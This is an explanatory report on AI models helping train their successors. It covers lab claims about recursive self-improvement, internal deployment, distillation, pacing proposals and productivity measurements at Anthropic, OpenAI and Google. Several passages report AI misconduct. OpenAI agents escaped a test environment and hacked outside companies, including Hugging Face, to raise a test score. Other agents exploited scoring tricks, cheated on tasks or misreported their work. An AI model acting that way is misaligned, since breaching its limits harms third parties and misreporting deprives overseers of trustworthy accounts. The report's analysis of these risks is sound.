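# AI models that help train their successors: what the labs know, and what they release or withhold

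## What does it mean for a model to help train its successor?

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process that sets these weights. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models yet built, or models close to them, and are called frontier developers or frontier labs. For most of AI's history, people did every part of this work. Frontier labs now give some of it to models they have already built, which write code for training the next model, make some of its practice material, grade its answers, and run and analyse experiments. This practice is called recursive training. AI research automation is the share of AI research and engineering work that models do instead of people.

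The idea dates to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could help design even more capable ones, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises it. His term for the runaway improvement that might follow, "intelligence explosion", is still used.

### How a frontier model gets made

Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Developers first collect text, code and images, largely from the internet, then clean them, remove duplicates and filter out what they don't want. An existing model can do much of the sorting, and it can also write new training material, called synthetic data. The need for synthetic data is growing because the supply of internet data is on course to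 be too small to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

In pretraining, the next stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little when the model's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which later stages shape for particular uses. An older model can write and test the training software, watch the run for faults, and look for changes that make the same run cheaper, but it can't replace the chips.

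Post-training then refines the base model. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people who say which answers they prefer or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks whether the answer is right. An existing model can write the problems, and it can stand in for the human rater where no software can check the answer.

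Between rounds of post-training, the developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves, and continues until the results are good enough. Models can help build and grade these evaluations too. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report from a team at Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, describes this in unusual detail. The team built a small open model using AI agents (models that plan and use tools over many steps) at every stage. Language models proposed test questions and wrote scoring programs, and researchers checked and approved them. Programs scored the questions that a rule could settle, and a separate model graded the rest using written rubrics. If a grading model has the same blind spots as the model it grades, it will miss the same faults.

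Finally, the developer connects the model to a chat interface, web access, filters and other software, decides whether to release the result, and monitors it in use.

None of these stages includes the research used to decide what each should look like. The research group Epoch AI found standard job classifications too coarse to track that research. For example, O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists one task for the job closest to a frontier researcher as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI drew up a finer list with six phases: decide what to work on, design the idea, build code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyse the results, and communicate them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to classify the company's use of coding agents. The agents do work in all six, though high-level planning is still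 a minimal fraction of their output.

### Four degrees of help

"Self-improvement" covers very different things. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers and mainly distinguishes systems that refine themselves within fixed bounds from open-ended loops. The debate about successors needs to distinguish four degrees of self-improvement, which people often merge: assistance, automation of most tasks under human direction, full recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion.

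In assistance, a person owns the task and a model does parts of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a good example. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computing cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested environment settings one at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would normally have needed two or three days. Claude did nearly all the work, but a person chose the problem, assigned it and took back the result.

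Automation under human direction begins when models carry out whole projects. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-based agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which was a substantial contribution because most open problems don't come with a score. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

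In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the end point of automation, a model designs and trains its successor without people driving the steps. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have not reached it. Agents, automated tests and data centres working together would qualify as RSI if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that RSI doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

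Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better models enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better models. The term describes how fast progress happens, whereas recursive self-improvement (RSI) describes who does the work. The two are easy to separate in theory, but even careful researchers conflate them. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a definition of "intelligence explosion" that included both exponential growth and, past a certain point, no further need for human intervention. Someone who expects exponential growth but thinks humans will still be needed has no clear way to answer a question that uses this definition.

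Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which models get very good at coding, then become more autonomous, then make discoveries of their own. They may well be right about the order, but their forecast doesn't show that one stage must follow another, and each step has a different obstacle.

AI assistance can be widespread without automating the whole job, because models are much better at some tasks than at others. In an earlier survey, staff at Anthropic reported using Claude in 60% of their work, while most said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. Nine of the people who built ZGCM-1 found the same unevenness when they rated 11 kinds of work on a five-level scale of autonomy. Running experiments scored level 4, where the AI plans and iterates on its own within objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithm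 both scored level 2, where the AI follows procedures that people specify, and no rater put either above level 3. These ratings are nine people's opinions of their own project, a 7-billion-parameter model, so they may not apply to the big labs.

An AI can automate nearly every task without choosing which tasks to do. On the ZGCM-1 scale, the AI also picks the research objectives at level 5, but not at level 4. Anthropic describes the remaining human advantage as research taste, or skill in choosing which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Anthropic allows that models may eventually acquire this skill, as they have others, or that it may require an idea nobody has had yet. High scores on tasks that someone else has chosen can't show which is right.

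A fully automatic loop does not necessarily speed up, either. Chan and colleagues list four frictions, and full automation removes only one of them, the tasks that resist automation. Each further advance may still take more research effort than the last. Experiments still need chips, and training still needs data. A large training run can take three months or more, even if a model starts it. Acceleration depends on whether research labour grows fast enough to overcome these frictions, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) ties the threshold to that balance rather than to a particular level of intelligence.

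The degrees also don't have to be reached in order, since some acceleration could come while people are still involved. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, the speed-up would compound as each researcher directs far more work than before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level to superhuman AI, says full autonomy makes an explosive transition more likely but doesn't include it in the definition of the term.

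### Who gets to use the model

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not people outside can use it too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term more narrowly, for systems available exclusively to their developer. Every frontier lab deploys its models internally in the broad sense, but the narrow sense covers only labs that are keeping a model from outside users.

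A limited release gives the model to selected outside users. A public release opens it to everyone, usually through a product or a paid interface (an API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights (the model's parameters) stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time. In an open-weights release, the most open kind, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter them, and nobody can withdraw them.

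One model can pass through several of these. Claude Mythos Preview appears twice in Anthropic's charts, first labeled "internal access" and then without that label. The release gap is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release.

Distillation means training a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For example, the Chinese lab DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on worked reasoning from its large R1 model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art one. Distillation can't directly advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to start from. But it helps others catch up with a model even if its weights are secret, because they need only its outputs.

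A developer can also distil its own model. A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to keep a large base model unreleased and "distill it themselves to their cheaper models". A company that did this could bring out a new product every few months and never release its best model.

### The two views

On one view, frontier labs will keep releasing their best models because they spend enormous sums, have investors to satisfy, and face rivals who will sell whatever a lab holds back. A startup founder told Field and colleagues, "Holding a model back is expensive", and said the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year.

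On the other view, the labs already know that models can help build their successors, so a lab's best model is worth most to it in-house. Selling the model would help competitors, tie up chips the lab needs for its own research, and expose the model to distillation. A lab that reasons this way also has reason to say little about it. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it likely that a growing number of the most capable systems would stay inside the labs that built them, "possibly for the entirety of their service period".

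Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that companies would differ. The group was small (25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part), and their expectations in 2025 aren't evidence of what the labs have done since.

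The two views can both be true, because one is about whether labs know that models can help build their successors, and the other is about whether labs release their best models. A lab could be certain that its models speed up research and still sell them, because sales help pay for the chips the research runs on, and its own staff can keep using a model after customers get it. Another lab could think RSI is fantasy and still withhold a model because it is dangerous, too expensive to serve, or too easy to copy. A lab's decision to release or withhold a model therefore doesn't show whether it takes recursive training seriously. The two views conflict only over how long the release gap is and whether the model released at the end of it is the one the lab's own researchers are using.

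## Have the leading labs already concluded that this is possible?

A lab might think recursive self-improvement (RSI) is possible, be working towards it, say it has part of it, or say it has all of it. These four positions are easy to confuse. For example, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) credited Anthropic with the view that AI will soon be able to advance itself without human involvement. But Anthropic had written that RSI isn't here, isn't inevitable, and could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

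By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they think RSI is possible, and OpenAI had said it steers its research towards RSI. Leaders at both companies describe something they already have as an early form of RSI, but neither company claims to have full RSI. It's harder to establish when the companies came to hold these views, because they may have held them before saying so.

### The conjecture that OpenAI knew first

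In January 2025 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen commented on o1 and o3, OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Branwen wrote that the point of a model like o1 is largely "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's o1 works for a long time on a hard problem, goes down several dead ends and eventually finds the right answer. OpenAI cuts out the dead ends and trains the next model on the clean solution. That model can then quickly reach what o1 needed a long search to find, and can start its own long searches from a stronger position. Gwern compared this to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself and became superhuman yet needed little compute to run.

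If progress works that way, chips that are serving customers aren't available to make training data. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to release o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1. Gwern also thought Anthropic had apparently kept a large Claude model private and distilled it into a smaller one, and that Google probably had a large reasoning model it wasn't talking about.

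Gwern also based the inference on the mood of OpenAI's staff, who sounded almost euphoric on social media. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in November 2024 that he could see a path on which the company's work kept compounding. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) and was now aiming for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gwern suggested that OpenAI's people might think they had reached the point of recursive self-improvement, and that a model one or two generations after o3 would automate the rest of AI research. The comment was an attempt to work out what OpenAI thought, and Gwern added a note to say that he did not share this belief.

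Some of this was public at the time. Within a month of Gwern's comment, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, described much the same mechanism in his newsletter. On 10 February 2025, he wrote in *Import AI 399* that "recursive development is here" (Clark, 2025). His example was a startup that had used an openly released Chinese reasoning model to help build a dataset that would be used to train more powerful models. The dataset included 777,000 mathematics problems and 144,000 coding problems.

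The evidence from mood is weak. One reader replied that the most excited accounts belonged to people who had never shown that they worked at OpenAI, while confirmed employees mostly kept quiet or played the excitement down. The evidence from releases is mixed at best, since OpenAI put o1-pro on sale, contrary to what the theory predicts. A lab might also keep a large model private because it costs too much to serve.

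Another reader asked where the feedback comes from. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and software can check the final answer to many mathematics problems, but nothing comparable exists for a summary of a book. Even in mathematics, o1 often reached the right answer with a wrong proof, so training on solutions with correct answers could also teach bad reasoning. This seems like a serious gap in the argument, because a loop that works for checkable problems doesn't obviously extend to deciding which research is worth doing.

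The best evidence for the conjecture came much later, from inside OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a research project called RLSlow. In mid-2023 it produced the first results that made him and his colleagues confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert people. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, more than a year after those results.

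OpenAI did have a private result about reasoning that changed what its future chief scientist expected, long before outsiders could see the product. But Pachocki doesn't say that anyone concluded in 2023, or in January 2025, that models could build their successors. He gives his expectation about RSI later in the essay, after remarking that OpenAI's understanding has changed since 2023, and he attributes it to "internal results" that he neither dates nor describes. If OpenAI's staff did think in January 2025 that they were one or two models away from automating AI research, they were too optimistic, since twenty months later the company was claiming to have only a research intern.

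### From remarks to targets

In 2025 the labs made modest public claims to have achieved part of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In May Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, and reported that its improvements had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models had therefore helped train their own family, but only in a narrow way, since people supplied the code and the scoring method and AlphaEvolve searched for better code. In July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly.

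In October 2025 Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). Dated targets are better evidence that a company believes this is possible than a remark about glimpses, because everyone can see when the company misses them.

On 6 September 2026, the same day as Pachocki's essay, OpenAI announced that it had met its target for the intern. By OpenAI's definition, an intern can do clearly specified research tasks that people assign and direct, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose this definition and did the measuring itself. It reported that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. That is compatible with working "under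 human direction", but it means the intern often needs help with a day's work.

Some descriptions of the 2028 target are much more ambitious than others. OpenAI describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Lermen (2026), in a preprint on RSI, says Pachocki predicted a "fully automated" research system by 2028. Only this last description is close to RSI. OpenAI could meet its own version of the target with people still supervising every project.

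The modest wording does not, however, imply doubt about whether RSI can work. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned RSI safely, which is an admission about safety rather than feasibility. Pachocki is blunter, writing that the core challenge of automating AI research is not "getting there" but getting there in a way that keeps people involved. He reports a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could be sustained into RSI, one of the clearest statements of belief from a senior scientist at any lab.

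Pachocki's reasons are mostly about computing power. OpenAI decided around 2017 that progress comes chiefly from running simple methods on larger computers, with new algorithms discovered along the way. He sees automated research as a more dramatic version of the same thing. Once models can do research, a lab can use more chips to do more research, including research on better chips. His argument extrapolates from a long trend and assumes that no stage of research will remain a bottleneck despite better models and more computing power.

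Pachocki also says that OpenAI is pursuing RSI, and that it focuses its research there because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but doesn't prioritise this because RSI and automated alignment research are more urgent. He adds that none of this means researchers collectively should pursue a great acceleration. Kahn finds the argument circular, because Pachocki's best reason for quickly training smarter models is to defend against the dangers of other smart models, yet he also wants labs to slow down. I don't think OpenAI resolves this, but the arguments for training quickly and for slowing down both assume that models will keep getting much more capable.

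Anthropic's position is more hedged. In June 2026 it set out three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because scaling doesn't produce research taste, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since no capability it can measure has yet stopped improving. In the second, automation goes much further but humans still direct it. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading. The third is full recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Anthropic calls plausible.

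Clark, who co-wrote that piece, had made a stronger claim a month earlier. Lermen reports that Clark gave a 60% probability to AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The two statements are compatible if human direction is a temporary stage, but a reader who saw only the company's text would probably guess a lower number.

### What counts as having part of it

Anthropic's June text reserves the term RSI for full autonomy and says "we are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that RSI "is starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. He used the term much more loosely, for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also claims that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. But because the two texts define RSI differently,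 the change in wording doesn't show that Anthropic crossed a threshold in between.

OpenAI has used similar language, reporting "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in its existing systems by June 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Elon Musk said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved as xAI improved its Grok models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The same article notes that some companies count any use of AI feedback to improve models as RSI, while others reserve the term for full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that on a grounded view a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

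The labs plainly have RSI under the loose definition, and had it before most of them used the term, but none of these companies claims to have it under the strict one. Most of the interesting disagreement is about claims that fall between the two definitions, such as "Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development", which means that Claude can do most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under supervision.

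### Asking to be slowed down

Proposals to slow automated AI research are also evidence that the people making them think it could work, since there is little reason to limit something you think won't. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their premise was that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

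OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi, lists Pachocki, Amodei, Clark and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. It also reproduces an early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The statement is therefore a poor guide to what the average employee thinks, but a better guide to what people with access to the internal results think, because several of the signatories run the research.

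The signatories don't all believe the same thing, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, only that there should be a plan. Zvi thinks the drafters kept parts of the text ambiguous so that more people could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticised the text for playing down the danger, but he called the passage on automating research "solid". The wording probably reflects the minimum that signatories believe, with many believing something stronger.

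On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman afterwards said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His stated reason was to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, so the remark is evidence of worry about powerful models in general more than of a belief about RSI.

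In his September essay, Amodei gives RSI as his first reason for wanting to slow down and the Hugging Face incident as his second. He proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate globally. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

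In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". One proposed limit would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would restrict internal deployment, not sales to the public. Even if training took no time, a lab could take only four to six such steps a year. The proposal makes little sense unless Amodei expects labs to put each new model to work on its successor almost immediately.

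OpenAI's November proposals address a slightly different issue, how to limit AI development. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki called for industry-wide limits, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their plan shows that they take superintelligence seriously, but it would make sense whether or not labs reached superintelligence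 through RSI.

### Do they mean it?

The obvious objection is that a company gains from sounding close to a breakthrough. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. An investor who believes that Claude will soon build better Claudes has a reason to pay more for the shares. Karpf worries mainly about who gets to set the rules. A leading company that helps write them could end up protecting its lead, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and "regulatory capture".

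The reply is that these companies are inviting rules that would burden them heavily. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could find and report embarrassing things. A mandatory wait would leave a lab's most valuable research tool idle for two or three months. A company that only wanted to impress investors could talk about its models' abilities without asking for restrictions.

This reply is right about the evaluators, whom Anthropic invited in without any guarantee that rivals would follow. It's weaker on the other proposed restrictions, because most would bind every lab, and the leading lab would keep its lead if all of them slowed by the same amount. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's June offer to slow down or pause also depended on other frontier developers verifiably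 doing the same.

Restrictions that a lab has already imposed on itself are more informative, and OpenAI has published some figures. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that computing power allotted to Astra-class work fell by a further 59% over the next week, but that increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. The pause was a real sacrifice, while the later restriction seems to have been a smaller one than it first appears, since researchers found other uses for the chips.

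The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a different complaint in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that a lab which has the best model and wants a slowdown should stop its own staff from using that model for frontier research, while giving everyone else access. Anthropic was doing the reverse. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic's stated wish to slow down, but it's no reason to doubt that Anthropic believes in recursive training, because a lab that believed in it would use its best model to build the next one.

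The labs' incentive to exaggerate matters most when only they can check a claim. OpenAI's targets are public, and it would be strange for the company to organise its research around RSI while privately thinking RSI impossible. But OpenAI assessed its own intern, and Pachocki's confidence rests on results he hasn't published. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the labs are sincere much more easily than whether they are right.

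## How much of the work of building models do models do now?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published measurements of their own staff and models since June 2026. By their account, models write most of the code and can beat skilled people at experiments with a fixed goal, but people still make most of the choices. Google has published less. In a statement for a risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Google said its staff use AI "in almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", and to varying degrees in design and in coming up with research ideas (quoted by Chan and colleagues).

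*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies choose what to measure, and they mostly choose things that are easy to count, such as lines of code or hours of computer time. Any of these can rise a great deal without the next model arriving sooner.

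### Writing code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software after review. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude. It thinks this understates the share, because the tracing misses some lines and the remainder includes files that other software generates. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code that are never merged.

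The 80% figure is probably about right as a measure of who types the code, but it leaves out the rest of the work. An engineer who decides what a program should do, explains it to Claude and rejects two bad drafts has done a good part of the job without writing a line.

Anthropic's engineers also merge more code than they used to. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

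Anthropic points out that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. But there's another reason to expect inflated numbers. Code now takes so little effort to produce that people ask for code they would once have done without. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so its value lies in the reduction in errors rather than in four years of labour saved.

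Code has multiplied outside the labs as well. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. The rate rose roughly fourteenfold, but the usefulness of the world's software presumably hasn't risen as much.

Still, eight times as much code probably reflects some real gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that under standard economic assumptions, it implies that coding agents alone make each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. Part of his argument covers the case where the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, because every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If an engineer used to split her time equally between the two and coding became instantaneous, she could spend all her time on the other work and finish twice as many projects,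 producing twice as much code. More generally, if coding took a share *s* of her time, her code output could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). An eightfold rise would require her to have spent at least seven-eighths of her time coding, which is more than most researchers do.

So either the rest of the job is not a strict bottleneck, or much of the new code isn't needed. A commenter on Kwa's post described the second possibility from experience. They could now test more product ideas, more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion. It is hard to settle the dispute using the eightfold figure, because nobody has measured what the extra code was worth.

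In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra work they did only because AI made it easy. But people aren't good at this sort of estimate, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

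Surveys of productivity are hard to interpret, partly because people can mean different things by "more productive". In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Controlled trials avoid relying on people's impressions of their own speed by timing developers with and without AI.

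To check whether the code works, Anthropic has a separate Claude read coding sessions and count each one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The mix of tasks changes as people learn what to delegate, so some of the rise may come from better requests. A Claude judge could also miss faults that a Claude coder tends to make.

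Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about how readable Claude's code is, though many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it merges. Anthropic ran this reviewer over its past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

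### Running experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

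This test is good for comparing models because the task stays the same from one release to the next. The 52-times speed-up is much less informative on its own, because it depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The human figure is the time a person needs to reach a 4-times speed-up, so it doesn't show how far the same person would get in a month.

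Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which gives some idea of what this kind of search can do for a real training run. Novikov and colleagues described the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It keeps a collection of programs, Gemini models propose changes to them, and an automatic test scores each new version. The best versions become starting points for further changes. Google's engineers used it on a matrix multiplication routine for training Gemini, and it found a way of splitting up the calculation that made the routine 23% faster on average.

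The gap between 23% and 1% illustrates Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process saves time only in proportion to that part's share of the total. If making a routine 23% faster saves 1% of the run, the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of it. That 1% is still worth millions of dollars when a run costs hundreds of millions, and AlphaEvolve is unusually good evidence because Google measured the effect on the training of its own models. But the evidence is old, since the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve used are well over a year behind the current ones. Experts had already tuned the code it improved, whereas Anthropic's test starts from code with plenty of room for improvement.

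In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They beat the two human researchers by 97% to 23%, but the agents worked for 800 hours, while the two people worked for a week, or perhaps 80 hours in total. Hour for hour, the agents may not have been better researchers. The result does show that a lab could buy those 800 hours for about $22.50 each, much less than it pays its research staff.

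The agents also had a score to improve. When every idea is scored within hours, an agent can try many and keep whatever raises the score, including tricks that work only in that set-up. This may be why the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, although many small-model findings that don't rely on such tricks also fail on large models.

Models also show signs of progress on less clearly defined work. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also report that models sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. When an agent misreports an experiment, discovering this can take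 more time than the agent saved.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested its models' judgement using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step.

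Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. With only 129 moments, chance could move either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than it looks.

This comparison favors the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake. To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

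The second sample shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer answers written by Claude, because such a judge would have favoured the models in both samples. It also shows that the 64% doesn't apply to research judgement in general. Suppose researchers go wrong in a share *p* of these moments, and the two samples are typical of the bad and good moments respectively. The model then wins 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of all comparisons. This is more than half only if *p* is above about 0.68, so replacing the human's choices with the model's would improve on them only if researchers were making a mistake more than two-thirds of the time.

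A model can still be useful without replacing anyone. If a researcher knew she was about to waste an afternoon, she would benefit from a second opinion that is better than her own 64% of the time. Usually she can't tell, and a model that also produces objections to her good ideas could make things worse.

Hindsight is still a problem in the second sample, because the judge has the outcome of the human's choice, but nobody tried the model's suggestion. This probably makes humans look too bad when they were wrong and too good when they were right, so it may explain part of the difference between 64% and 20%. A cleaner test would run both suggestions and compare how far each got, but that would cost much more.

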